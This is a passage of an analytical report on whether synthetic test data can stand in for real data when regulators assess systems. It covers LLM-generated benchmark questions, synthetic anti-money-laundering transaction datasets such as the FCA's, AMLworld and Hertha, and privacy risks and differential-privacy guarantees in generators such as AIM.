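Language models can write test questions far more cheaply than people can. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about numbers, following the rules of the originals. Sixteen language researchers judged 65% of the generated negation questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. For the number questions, the figures were 81% and 78%.

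The generated tests were nevertheless easier. After removing invalid and ambiguous questions, Gill and colleagues gave both versions to five models, with these scores out of 100:

| Model | Negation, human | Negation, generated | Numbers, human | Numbers, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
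| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On questions about numbers, the models ranked in the same order on the generated questions as on the human-written ones, but scored an average of 21 points higher. On questions about negation, GPT-4o ranked last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones. The models may also have seen the older, human-written questions during training, which would have raised their scores on those questions and made the difference in difficulty look smaller than it is. The experts had not noticed any problem with the generated questions and, if anything, preferred them. Expert review of a regulator's test cases may likewise confirm that each case follows the typology without showing that the cases are as hard as real ones.

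In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) made a comparison closer to real use. They tested systems that search a collection of documents and use a language model to write an answer from the passages they find. For two of the four collections, the real questions came from people using such a system at a software company. An expert chose the sensible questions and corrected the system's answers to create the answer key. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions.

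When the researchers varied only the search settings, the synthetic and real questions ranked the systems similarly. On two of the main measures, the average agreement was equivalent to putting five of six pairs of systems in the same order. When they kept the settings fixed and changed the language model, the agreement largely disappeared, and on some measures the order reversed. They compared only four or five systems at a time, so two systems trading places in a ranking changes the measured agreement a lot.

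The synthetic questions also did not reveal a weakness in systems that retrieved only one passage. They tended to be specific, and a single passage was usually enough to answer them. Real users asked vaguer questions, on which those systems did noticeably worse. A test can miss a defect if none of its cases depend on the weak part of the system.

The rankings probably changed partly because models do better on questions written by a related model. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found this bias in a test of search engines. Nearly all systems scored higher on synthetic queries, and those that used the same language model as the test's makers had an extra advantage. The result comes from one test collection. A regulator could reduce the risk by using several models to write its cases, or one that no firm under examination uses.

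Other studies have had better results. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports average correlations with human-made tests of 0.95 for scores and 0.97 for rankings. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a score correlation of 0.74 for tests written by one group of models and a rank correlation of 0.92 for tests written by Llama 4 Maverick.

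These correlations can be high even when the scores are far apart, because correlation ignores a constant difference. In Gill and colleagues' test about numbers, the human and generated scores had a correlation of 0.94, although the generated test overstated performance by 21 points. Such a test could be fine for choosing between models but very misleading about whether any of them is good enough.

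### Where the results differ

The table compares what carried over from the synthetic test to the real one. "Weaknesses" means particular faults, such as too many false alerts.

| Study and material | Scores | Rankings | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Breugel and colleagues, British cancer patients | Within 2.3 points on average | Kept | Not compared |
| Hoang Thanh and colleagues, bank data, plain sample | Error rate doubled | Best model came last | Not compared |
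| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, best two face collections | Close on accuracy, far off at strict thresholds | Mostly kept | Not compared |
| Zhi and colleagues, road debris | Too low | Kept, with only first place certain | False alerts exaggerated |
| Zhi and colleagues, people and vehicles | Too high | Best program came last | Not compared |
| Gill and colleagues, reading tests | Too high | Kept on one test of two | Not compared |
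| van Elburg and colleagues, document questions | Too high | Kept for search settings only | One hidden |

Synthetic scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Questions written by language models were too easy, while the synthetic bank records and road debris were too hard. A supervisor therefore has to measure the gap between synthetic and real scores for each kind of test, and can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount.

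Synthetic and real tests agreed more often on rankings than on scores. Several of the exceptions involved systems of different designs, such as Faster R-CNN against newer detectors or one company's language model against another's. Comparisons between different settings of a single system were more consistent. If the same holds for sanctions screening, a regulator's test would be more reliable for comparing a bank's new threshold with its old one than for ranking two vendors' products. The face study is a counterexample, since its 24 programs had several designs and the best collections still ranked them well.

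Those programs also ranged from very good to poor, which makes them easier to rank. Supervised firms' systems can be much closer in performance. Eleven of the Swedish banks were less than a percentage point apart on exact names, and no synthetic test in these experiments was accurate enough to rank systems that close.

The researchers also had the advantage of real data from which to build their tests, and real scores that showed which tests had worked. MorphFace and Vec2Face were the best of 12 collections, but this was clear only from the comparison with real photographs. A regulator without real cases might reasonably have picked a collection designed for testing, which would have been one of the worst choices.

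The models' developers also had nothing to gain from the results. In most of the experiments, the researchers ran finished models without adjusting them to the test, whereas a supervised firm has a reason to make such adjustments. Finally, even the "real" test sets were selected from real life. The cancer researchers balanced their patient sample, and the software company's expert removed irrelevant questions. The gap between a synthetic score and performance in daily use could therefore be larger than the gap these experiments measured.

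## Synthetic transactions for testing money-laundering detection

The right answers in a sanctions test come from an official list, but anyone building a test of transaction monitoring has to invent the crime and decide what it looks like. The FCA published an account of one such dataset in April 2026. IBM, a Danish bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, have helped to build others. Of these teams, only the Danish one has published a comparison of results on its synthetic data and on real cases.

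### Why this is harder than testing name matching

Screening software can judge a name on its own, but a laundering payment usually looks ordinary until someone sees the payments before and after it, often in other people's accounts. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša et al., 2023) gives an example with three accounts. A sends C $1,400 by cheque on 3 May, C wires 1,200 Swiss francs to D on 1 June, and D pays A $1,100 on 7 July. This circular flow is a strong sign of laundering. A and C share a bank, but D uses another, which sees only one payment in and one payment out, five weeks apart and involving different people. A tester therefore has to construct whole histories for several accounts and decide how much of them the bank under test can see.

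The innocent customers also matter more in a monitoring test than in a name test, where they serve only to measure false alerts and Finansinspektionen used only 200 of them. A monitoring system finds a planted scheme by how it differs from the ordinary payments around it. If the innocent customers behave too regularly, the criminals will stand out more than they would in a real bank, and if the innocent customers behave too erratically, even a good system will miss the criminals.

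Real cases are a poor guide for designing synthetic laundering, because banks seldom learn whether their suspicions were right. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* uses payments from DNB, Norway's largest financial group, where "suspicious" means that compliance staff investigated the payment thoroughly and, in most cases, then reported it. The authorities decide separately whether it was laundering, and the researchers didn't have those decisions. A test modelled on such cases would reproduce the bank's idea of laundering and miss whatever the bank tends to overlook.

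### How the FCA made its data

The FCA worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Plenitude and Napier AI. According to the FCA's project page, *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, the source data came from UK retail banking, and the team asked for no personal details. After experts added money-laundering typologies to the anonymised records, the team used the privacy-protecting model AIM to generate new customers, accounts and payments, linked as they would be in a bank.

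This order creates a problem because AIM generates each transaction independently. For example, an account in the source data might receive £9,000 and send it on in three parts the next day. AIM can learn that such accounts often have payments of these sizes, but it has no way to ensure that the generated payments occur in the right order. Gosland and colleagues say they therefore picked accounts from the generated data and built typologies around them. They thus describe adding typologies both before and after generation, but don't explain how the two steps fit together.

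If the team planted a scheme after generation, it knows exactly which payments the answer key should mark as laundering. If it planted the scheme only beforehand, the model generated the "laundering" labels too, and a payment with that label may no longer be part of any scheme.

The team shortened postcodes to their first half, since a full postcode could help identify someone. It left many oddities in the data and documented them, reasoning that data cleaner than a real bank's would be less useful for testing.

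The team then compared the synthetic data's statistics with those of the source data and found little divergence. It also judged the privacy protection sufficient. Finally, it tested whether established industry methods could find the planted typologies. Some typologies were easy to detect and others hard, as the team had wanted.

Gosland and colleagues give almost no figures. They don't state the number of customers, payments or planted schemes, the share of activity that is criminal, the size of the divergence or the detection rate for any typology. A reader can't tell whether detection rates ranged from 20% to 90% or from 85% to 95%. Even with better figures, the last check would be limited because it measures difficulty by what existing tools can find. A scheme that is moderately hard for those tools may still be much easier to detect than the schemes competent launderers use.

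### Known flaws in the data

Gosland and colleagues are much more forthcoming about the dataset's flaws. The most serious one for a test is probably that the transactions are independent of one another. A real customer's payments follow an order, such as rent going out after the salary arrives. If the generated customers have lost that order, the accounts with planted schemes may be the only ones where one payment leads to another. A detector that flagged any orderly sequence would then do very well on the test but produce a flood of false alerts at a real bank. The team tried to embed the typologies as naturally as it could, which may have reduced the problem. This would be easy to check with a crude program that only measures how orderly each account is. If the program finds the planted schemes, the data is too easy.

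Some generated customers have unusually many accounts, and the data also contains inconsistent branch codes and currency anomalies. Many monitoring systems could reasonably treat a large number of accounts as a warning sign. Such a system would raise false alerts on this data that it wouldn't raise on real customers, so its precision would look worse than it is.

The synthetic data also contains patterns that nobody designed. The team could not always tell whether a pattern came from a planted typology, the privacy protection or an interaction between them. Firms may treat accidental patterns as real signs of risk and adjust their systems to find them. If an accidental pattern looks just like laundering, a system that flags it is also scored as raising a false alert, even though an experienced investigator might have flagged it too.

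The dataset contains only known typologies, so it leaves out the methods that criminals use but nobody has identified yet. As with untested kinds of name, adding more examples of known schemes doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether a system would detect these methods. Gosland and colleagues recommend regular updates so that firms don't prepare for "yesterday's risks". They also warn that firms may optimise their systems for the embedded typologies without getting better at detecting laundering in general, and that a firm with good results may neglect to check its system against live data.

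### The sprint of May to July 2026

The FCA made the data for an innovation event, the Synthetic Data AML (anti-money laundering) Solution Sprint. According to the FCA's *TechSprints* page, the event was to run from 13 May to 8 July 2026, with a training camp, a development phase and a final showcase. Teams would use the data to test and demonstrate monitoring tools, including AI-based ones, and give the FCA feedback on it.

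The sprint was very different from a supervisory examination. Plenitude's *FCA Launches Synthetic Data AML Solution Sprint* (2026) describes it as a chance for firms to test and refine their systems. Organisers of a sprint want teams to study the data and adapt their tools to it, but in an examination this would spoil the result. The participants were also volunteers rather than a chosen sample of firms.

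As of early December 2026, the FCA does not appear to have published any results. High detection rates at the showcase would be weak evidence of how well the tools work in real use, since they would show only that teams with several weeks to work on the data could find what the experts had put there. If banks already use some of the tools, the FCA would learn far more by comparing how they rank on the sprint data with how they rank on alerts that investigators have since resolved.

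Supervisors may yet use the data. Gosland and colleagues want regulators to learn how to use synthetic data in supervision, and they list "integration into regulatory testing regimes" among the options for future access. The FCA would need fresh data for such a test, because the sprint's participants have already worked with this set.

### How rarity changes precision

A monitoring test, like a file of sanctioned names, usually contains a far larger share of true cases than a bank does, which inflates its precision. Let c be the share of cases that are criminal, d the detection rate, and f the share of honest cases that the system wrongly flags. Then

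precision = c × d ÷ (c × d + (1 − c) × f)

Take a detector that finds 80% of criminals and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, and run it on 100,000 customers:

| Share of criminals | Criminals | Criminals found | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 950 | 81% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the first row, four in five alerts are correct. In the last, investigators have to check 13 or 14 alerts to find one criminal.

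A regulator still has good reason to put extra crime in its test. The margin of error on a detection rate of 80% is about eight percentage points with 100 criminals and about one with 5,000. The regulator can publish d and f instead of the test's precision, and let each firm calculate its own precision for several plausible values of c.

Measuring f accurately enough is harder. To keep a precision of 81% when only 0.1% of customers are criminals, the detector could wrongly flag only about 19 of the 99,900 honest ones. A tester would need roughly half a million honest customers to measure a rate that low to within a fifth of its value. These synthetic customers would also have to be unusual in realistic ways, since unusual customers set off false alerts. If real honest customers set off the detector twice as often as synthetic ones, so that f is 2% instead of 1%, the precision in the last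 row falls from 7% to 4%.

### How other datasets plant the crime

The four other datasets differ in what they label. IBM's AMLworld labels individual payments. Aurora and Hertha are both projects of the BIS's research arm, but Aurora labels people and businesses while Hertha labels accounts. SynthAML, built from the records of the Danish bank Spar Nord, labels alerts.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the "crime" | Best results |
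|---|---|---|---|
| AMLworld | Six sets of 5 to 180 million payments | Simulated criminals launder their income | F1 of 24% to 66%, depending on the set |
| Aurora | 155,250 people and businesses, 29 institutions, six countries, two months | Planted schemes of two broad kinds | About 80% of launderers found, using data from all six countries |
| Hertha | 1.8 million accounts, 308 million payments, one year | 2,000 planted schemes of ten typologies | 49% of illicit accounts found by standard machine learning, with help from the payment system |
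| SynthAML | 20,000 alerts, over 16 million payments | None planted; a model imitates the bank's decisions to report or dismiss | Weak sorting of alerts, described below |

F1 is a kind of average of detection rate and precision that is low if either is low. The results in the last column are not comparable, because finding one account in a scheme is a different task from finding every payment.

#### What counts as laundering

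AMLworld simulates people, companies and banks. Some of the people earn money from crimes such as smuggling, extortion or illegal gambling. They pass it on through eight set patterns, including circles like the one described above, or spend it on business expenses such as wages and supplies. The program tracks the criminal money and labels every payment that contains any of it as laundering. If A pays B $100 of criminal money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, all three payments are labeled as laundering.

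These labels are complete, unlike any bank's, but some are very hard for a detector to match. In one of the two largest sets, about four-fifths of the laundering payments follow none of the eight patterns. When a crime boss pays an employee's wages, the payment may look exactly like an honest employer's, so a detector that misses it is not necessarily faulty. A low detection rate on AMLworld therefore reflects the definition of laundering as well as the quality of the detector. Before setting a minimum detection rate, a regulator would have to decide which of these payments a bank should catch.

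Between 1 in 1,948 and 1 in 807 payments are laundering, depending on the data set. Altman and colleagues found laundering much harder to detect in the sets with less of it. On the medium-sized set with more crime, a graph neural network, which learns from the network of accounts and payments, found 47% of laundering payments with a precision of 69%. On the medium-sized set with less crime, it found 20% with a precision of 37%. Crime was about half as common in that set, but by the formula above, this alone would have lowered precision only to about 51%, so rarity accounts for only part of the fall. The criminals in that set also launder less often and over longer periods, which leaves fewer traces to connect.

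#### Schemes and detectors from the same experts

In the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, conventional rules applied by each institution to its own data found at most 25% of the launderers, while a graph neural network with data from all institutions and countries found about 80%. The two setups differ in both detection method and available data. Machine learning had already more than doubled the detection rate of the rules when each institution worked alone, so better access to data accounts for only part of the gain.

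The planted schemes either passed money through layers of accounts or used "smurfing", in which many small transactions stay below the reporting threshold. The detectors' inputs came from financial crime research and compliance experts, and included a measure of how close transactions came to reporting thresholds. That measure is sensible, but the smurfing schemes were designed around the same thresholds, and real launderers' schemes may not match the detectors' inputs as closely.

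Other choices probably made the task easier too. No scheme lasted more than 14 days, so the circle in the example above, which took over nine weeks, could not have appeared in the data. No record had missing fields, and every institution used the same format. The project's scope excluded detection on real data, and the BIS Innovation Hub concluded afterwards that real-world trials were essential.

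#### New typologies

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England, partly tested detectors on kinds of crime that were missing from their training data. The team trained a model on anonymised bank data to generate payment histories for artificial UK customers, and checked the results against real payment statistics. It then used a simulation to add criminal schemes. The detectors learned from seven types of scheme, and then had to find accounts involved in those seven and in three others.

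A bank working alone found 52% of the illicit accounts for the known typologies and 33% for the new ones. This may be the most useful result in the report for a regulator, because a test made only of known typologies can't measure that drop. The drop may overstate the effect of novelty, since the three new typologies may simply be harder to detect than the seven known ones. It may also understate the effect, because one of the three has the same network shape as a known typology, a "stack" in which money moves through successive layers of accounts. Detectors might do much worse on an entirely unfamiliar method.

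The choice of typologies also affected which detector scored best. The team used average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all alert thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. For a bank working alone, XGBoost scored 0.52 on known typologies and a newer deep-learning model scored 0.49. On new typologies, XGBoost scored 0.13 and the deep-learning model scored 0.19. A regulator that tested only known typologies would have preferred XGBoost, while a bank worried about new ones might sensibly choose the deep-learning model.

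Differences between individual typologies were even greater, with average precision above 75% for two of the ten and below 10% for several others. An overall score therefore depends mostly on how many schemes of each typology the designers included, just as an overall score for names depends on the mix of exact and altered names. Hertha's designers reported results by typology, and a supervisor should do the same.

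The rarity problem also applies here. About 1% of Hertha's accounts were illicit, a share the BIS considered realistic, and each detector flagged 1% of accounts. Because these shares were equal, each detector's precision equalled its detection rate. A bank working alone found 44% of illicit accounts overall, so roughly 56% of its flags were wrong. If the true share of illicit accounts were 0.1%, about 7% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

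The BIS calls Hertha's results successful compared with current practice, citing a Europol estimate that countries recover less than 2% of illicit funds. But recovering money is different from detecting laundering. To recover money, the authorities have to investigate a case, act on it and find the money still there, so the recovery rate could be below 2% even if banks detected a large share of laundering.

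#### What one bank can see

AMLworld and Hertha both allow a fairer test of a single bank, because a tester can filter the data down to that bank's own customers. On the medium-sized AMLworld set with less crime, Altman and colleagues found that the 30 banks with the most transactions had an average F1 of 4.9% when each used only its own data and 20.8% when they shared their data and a detector. A vendor that demonstrates its product on the whole network is therefore showing results that no bank could reproduce using only its own data. In Hertha, the payment system's view made a smaller difference, raising the share of illicit accounts that banks found from 44% to 49%.

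### Evidence that results carry over to real banks

Creators of synthetic payment data mostly defend its realism by describing its features. *AMLNet* (2025), which introduces another dataset, compares AMLworld, SynthAML and others by features such as the laundering stages and payment types they cover. A dataset could have all of these features and still make laundering far too easy to detect.

Altman and colleagues compare their synthetic dataset, AMLworld, with data from a real bank. A study of 180 million payments at a large Italian bank had found 855 instances of two laundering patterns, which Altman and colleagues convert to about one laundering payment in 21,000. AMLworld has one in 21,440 for the same patterns. This match offers limited reassurance. The original study gave only an upper limit on the size of each instance, so the conversion depends on an estimate. The study also counted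 only the cases that researchers found, so if they missed half, AMLworld has half as many as it should. And a similar number of schemes doesn't mean that they are similarly hard to detect. Altman and colleagues caution that performance on AMLworld may not translate directly to real data.

A detector trained on one synthetic dataset doesn't always work on another from the same generator. In one experiment, detectors were trained on the AMLworld datasets with more laundering and tested on those with less. On the medium-sized dataset, XGBoost's F1 was 30%, up from 28% when it was trained on that dataset itself. On the small dataset, F1 fell from 27% to zero. Since a detector can fail completely on new data from the generator that produced its training data, a good score on that generator's data is weak evidence that the detector will work at a real bank.

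#### The Danish comparison

The only direct evidence comes from Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*. They took 20,000 alerts that the bank Spar Nord had raised about private customers in 2020 and 2021, along with up to a year of payments before each alert. They fitted a statistical model to this data and used it to generate 20,000 synthetic alerts. They then trained six types of detector on alerts from 2020 to predict whether the bank would report or dismiss an alert, and tested them on alerts from 2021.

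Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen reported alert as more suspicious than a randomly chosen dismissed one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Trained and tested on synthetic data | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained and tested on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.1% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| LightGBM | 63.7% | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Random forest | 62.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
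| Neural network | 57.3% | 58.4% | 66.5% |
| Support vector machine | 56.3% | 54.9% | 67.6% |
| Decision tree | 52.0% | 52.3% | 56.4% |

The six detectors rank in the same order in the first two columns, and no detector's score differs by more than four points between them. Jensen and colleagues conclude that performance on the synthetic data can transfer to the real world, and that seems fair for comparing these detectors.

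A supervisor is interested in a different comparison, because a bank's system has usually learned from the bank's own customers. The detectors in the last column did, and most scored around 10 points higher or more, so the synthetic data had evidently lost much of what distinguishes reported alerts from dismissed ones. Jensen and colleagues do not report how the detectors trained on real data score on the synthetic test, so the nearest available check is to compare the first column with the last. Of the 15 pairs of detectors, 12 are in the same order in both columns, and the detectors in the other three pairs score within about one point of each other on real data. A supervisor using the synthetic test would have picked out the three best types of detector but underestimated their scores by 11 or 12 points.

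This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The synthetic data came from all the real alerts, including the 2021 alerts used as the real test, and all of them came from one bank. The labels are the bank's decisions, so a detector that repeats the bank's mistakes is scored as correct. The data leaves out customers who never set off an alert, so it can test how well a system sorts alerts but can't show how many launderers it misses.

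The synthetic data also lacks some of the detail that monitoring depends on. Real customers favour round sums such as 100 or 500 kroner, but these mostly disappear in the synthetic version. Round amounts are one of the warning signs that Hertha's designers built into their schemes. Jensen and colleagues also rescaled the payment amounts to protect confidentiality, so a bank couldn't run a rule about payments just below a reporting threshold. About 17% of the synthetic alerts are reported ones, whereas at real banks as many as 95% to 98% of alerts can be false. The share of reported alerts affects precision but not the scores in the table.

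#### Planting schemes in a bank's own records

A supervisor could avoid some of these problems by supplying only the money-laundering schemes. The bank would add them to a copy of its own recent records in a test environment and run its monitoring as usual, so the customer data would never leave the bank. Because the ordinary customers and their unusual behaviour would be real, the false alerts would be a fair sample of those the bank's staff deal with. The FCA's team created a similar dataset halfway through its project, when it added laundering typologies to real anonymised data.

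Adding synthetic laundering schemes to a bank's real transactions would be more work than sending out one file. The regulator would have to fit each scheme to the bank's products and customer types, which makes scores harder to compare between banks, and someone would have to check that the bank had added the schemes correctly. Some alerts counted as false would turn out to be real laundering that the bank had never noticed, so investigators would need to review a sample of them before anyone calculated the precision.

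## Privacy attacks, privacy guarantees and what they cost the test

A screening test built from altered sanctions entries can't expose a bank's customers, because its names come from a public list. Hand-written laundering schemes are just as safe if the experts invent them rather than copy a real case. Privacy becomes a problem when a program is trained on bank records, as AIM was for the FCA, because a program that imitates real customers well may expose some of them.

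Testing on the real records is usually worse for privacy. *Synthetic data to test the effectiveness of a vulnerable persons detection system* is a case study by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority. It describes a fictional bank that wants to test a vendor's product for detecting vulnerable customers from their income and spending. The bank chooses synthetic transactions because using real ones would create security risks and break the rule against using more personal data than necessary.

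### Working out who was in the data

In a membership inference attack, someone who holds the synthetic data tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the real data used to generate it. A successful attack can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. The Danish dataset SynthAML, for example, comes only from customers who had set off an alert, so anyone who could show that a neighbour was in the source data would know that the bank's system had flagged them.

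The landmark study, *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020), sets up the attack as a game. The data holder collects 999 records and tosses a coin to decide whether the 1,000th is the target's or a random person's. The holder then trains a generator on the 1,000 records and gives the attacker 1,000 synthetic ones. Beforehand, the attacker has trained similar generators on other people's records, with and without the target's, and a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.

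The attacker's "advantage" is how often they say "in the data" when the target was in it, minus how often they say so when the target wasn't. Random guessing scores 0, and an attacker who is always right scores 1.

The attacker did little better than guessing when the targets were chosen at random, but much better when they were five unusual patients in a set of Texas hospital records. The attacker's advantage was above 0.2 for four of them with all three of the ordinary generators in the study, and above 0.995 for one patient with CTGAN. A typical patient resembles many others, so adding one more hardly changes what a generator learns. But a patient with an exceptionally large bill may widen the range of bills in the synthetic data, which the attacker can see.

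These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew which generator the data holder used and had 10,000 similar real records to practise on. One record among 1,000 also influences the generator far more than one among a bank's millions. But the people whose privacy is at risk are the ones a crime test most needs to represent.

The FCA received its source data already anonymised, which helps but does not guarantee privacy. Stadler and colleagues also tested a conventional anonymisation procedure based on a description by NHS England. It protected two of the five unusual patients well, but one or more attacks had an advantage of at least 0.7 against each of the other three.

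### Why distance from real records is a poor measure of safety

Membership attacks take a lot of computation, so makers of synthetic data often measure how far each synthetic record is from the closest real one instead. The data passes if it is no closer to the generator's training records than a separate set of real records is.

In *The DCR Delusion* (DCR is "distance to closest record"), Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) checked this test against actual attacks. They combined three generators with three datasets and produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both the distance test and a stricter version with two further checks. They then attacked 100 unusual records in each combination, using 1,000 practice generators per record.

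The researchers scored each attack by the chance that it rates a dataset made with the target's record as more suspicious than one made without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In most combinations, attacks scored at least 0.6 on many records and at least 0.8 on some. To check that they hadn't just picked easy targets, the researchers attacked all 1,000 source records in one combination. The attack scored at least 0.6 on 200 of them and at least 0.8 on 54, although every dataset had passed.

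The distance test can miss a value that reveals someone was in the source data. Only one person in an American census dataset had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When CTGAN was trained with that person's record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained the value, and none did when the record was left out. A single synthetic record with that value therefore proved that the person was in the source data. But the synthetic records with that value differed enough from the person's in other ways that other synthetic records were closer to it.

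Yao and colleagues also attacked two diffusion models, a newer type of generator, trained on payment data from a Czech bank. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test. But the attack, using only the synthetic data, identified more than 5% of the source records in most datasets, and over 10% in some, without a single false claim. Each trial had only 200 outsiders, so the true rate of false claims could be a little above zero. Even so, a regulator should treat a distance score only as a check for near-copies.

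### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change a published output. Let M be a method with some randomness in it that turns real data into synthetic data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two source datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

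So adding one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and a generator produces a Dutch customer in 10% of runs without the real Dutch person's record. With the record, it may do so in at most 27% of runs. CTGAN's jump from 0% to 92% would break the limit for any ε unless δ was at least 0.92.

The limit also restricts how confident an attacker can become that someone is in the data. If the attacker starts with probability p, then, ignoring δ, the synthetic data can raise it to at most p ÷ (p + (1 − p)e^−ε), the formula used in *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026).

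| ε | Most that one record can multiply a probability by | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes values up to 10 as reasonable and widely used, because very low values often make the data useless. But the table shows that a limit of 10 guarantees almost nothing on its own. It is safe only if real attacks fall far short of the worst case, which is presumably why the guide also encourages developers to attack their own data.

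So far, real attacks do fall short. In *TAMIS* (2025), two versions of an attack designed for particular generators scored between 51 and 60 at ε = 10 and about 50 or 51 at ε = 1. Guessing would evidently score 50. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports that an attack on AIM data at ε = 10 did little better than chance. That attack covered only eight people and relied on distance, so it could have missed a leak like the Dutch one.

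Attacks are also getting faster. Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, designed one that first works out which columns a generator probably counted together, then looks for traces of the target in those columns. It needs about 50 practice runs and takes minutes, where earlier attacks took days. They tested it on three generators related to AIM, but not on AIM. The FCA has announced that it used AIM, so an attacker would know which generator produced the data.

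#### When the software breaks the promise

Stadler and colleagues tested two generators with ε set to 0.1, which should have kept the attacker's advantage below about 0.11, but it was above 0.9 for two of the unusual patients. The published software read the range of each column from the real data, a step the privacy guarantee didn't cover, so an extreme value still showed up in the output. After the researchers fixed this, the advantage fell within the limit for most of the patients.

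AIM has done better in a similar check. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) gave the attacker the easiest possible task. The source data held ten identical records, and the attacker had to tell whether it also held an eleventh that differed in every column. Converted into success rates, their results show that at ε = 1 the attacker was right about 58.5% of the time, just under the 58.9% that AIM's own privacy calculation allows. They mostly used a simplified version of AIM, but this is good evidence that the noise in their software works as intended.

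#### One payment or one customer

The definition protects one record, and in payment data a record may be a single payment. Removing a customer with 300 payments takes 300 steps, each of which can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so the ε for the customer is 300 times as large. A seemingly strict ε of 0.05 per payment becomes 15 per customer.

Gosland and colleagues write that the FCA's data protects both customers and transactions, and that the project "fully managed and mitigated" the remaining risks. They don't give ε or δ, say whether the privacy guarantee applies to a payment or a customer, or describe an attack on the data. The FCA could publish these details with very little risk, since the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows them.

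### How AIM decides what to keep

McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, describe a method that never copies records. It learns from tables of counts, such as how many accounts have each combination of account type and payment size:

1. AIM counts the values in each column separately, adds random noise to the counts, and fits a first model that treats the columns as unrelated.
2. It chooses a small set of columns whose combinations the model gets badly wrong. The choice is partly random, so that it doesn't give anyone away either.
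3. It counts the combinations in those columns and adds noise to every count.
4. It refits the model to all the noisy counts so far.
5. It repeats the last three steps until it has used up the privacy budget, meaning the total that ε and δ allow, and then draws artificial rows from the model.

In the second step, AIM estimates how much the model would gain from each table:

expected gain = current error − √(2/π) × σ × n

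The current error is the sum of the gaps between the real counts and the model's counts. The typical size of the noise is σ, and n is the number of combinations in the table. AIM also gives more weight to columns that matter for the user's purpose. With σ at 20, noise would add an expected error of about 160 to a table with 10 combinations and about 16,000 to one with 1,000. AIM therefore tends not to select large tables, although laundering often shows only in a combination of several columns.

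The noise is also equally large for every count in a table, whether the pattern is common or rare. Here are three invented patterns, again with σ at 20:

| Pattern | Real accounts | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Salary comes in, rent goes out | 40,000 | 0.05% |
| Cash deposits at several branches | 1,000 | 2% |
| The same deposits, all sent abroad within a day | 15 | 133% |

The first two patterns survive almost unchanged. The third could easily come out as 0 or 40.

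Even without noise, a rare pattern can also disappear if AIM never counts the relevant columns together. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts receive many small cash deposits, 1,000 send money abroad within a day, and 200 do both. A model fitted only to the separate totals will treat the two habits as unrelated and produce about 10 accounts with both, losing 95% of the suspicious combination while mostly preserving ordinary customers.

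Another method would probably not have spared the FCA this problem. *PRISMA* (2026), a project on car data, still picked AIM because it had performed best in a comparison of such methods. A regulator can help by telling AIM which sets of columns matter. If the regulator used a whole budget of ε = 1 on a single count, the standard method would add noise of only about 1.4, so a pattern of 15 accounts would still be visible. But the regulator can do this for only a few patterns, and it has to know them in advance.

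AIM can also calculate limits on its errors in the tables the user asked for, without any further loss of privacy. The FCA could use these limits to show which rare patterns in its data are reliable.

### How much accuracy rare groups lose

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the loss on about 490,000 American census records, in which white people outnumbered black people by about ten to one. They ran AIM on all the records together, then separately on each of four groups defined by race and sex. The table gives the percentage of each group's synthetic records that would have to change for the counts to match the real ones, averaged over all pairs of columns.

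| Privacy limit | White men, one model for all | Black men, one model for all | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| ε = 10 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
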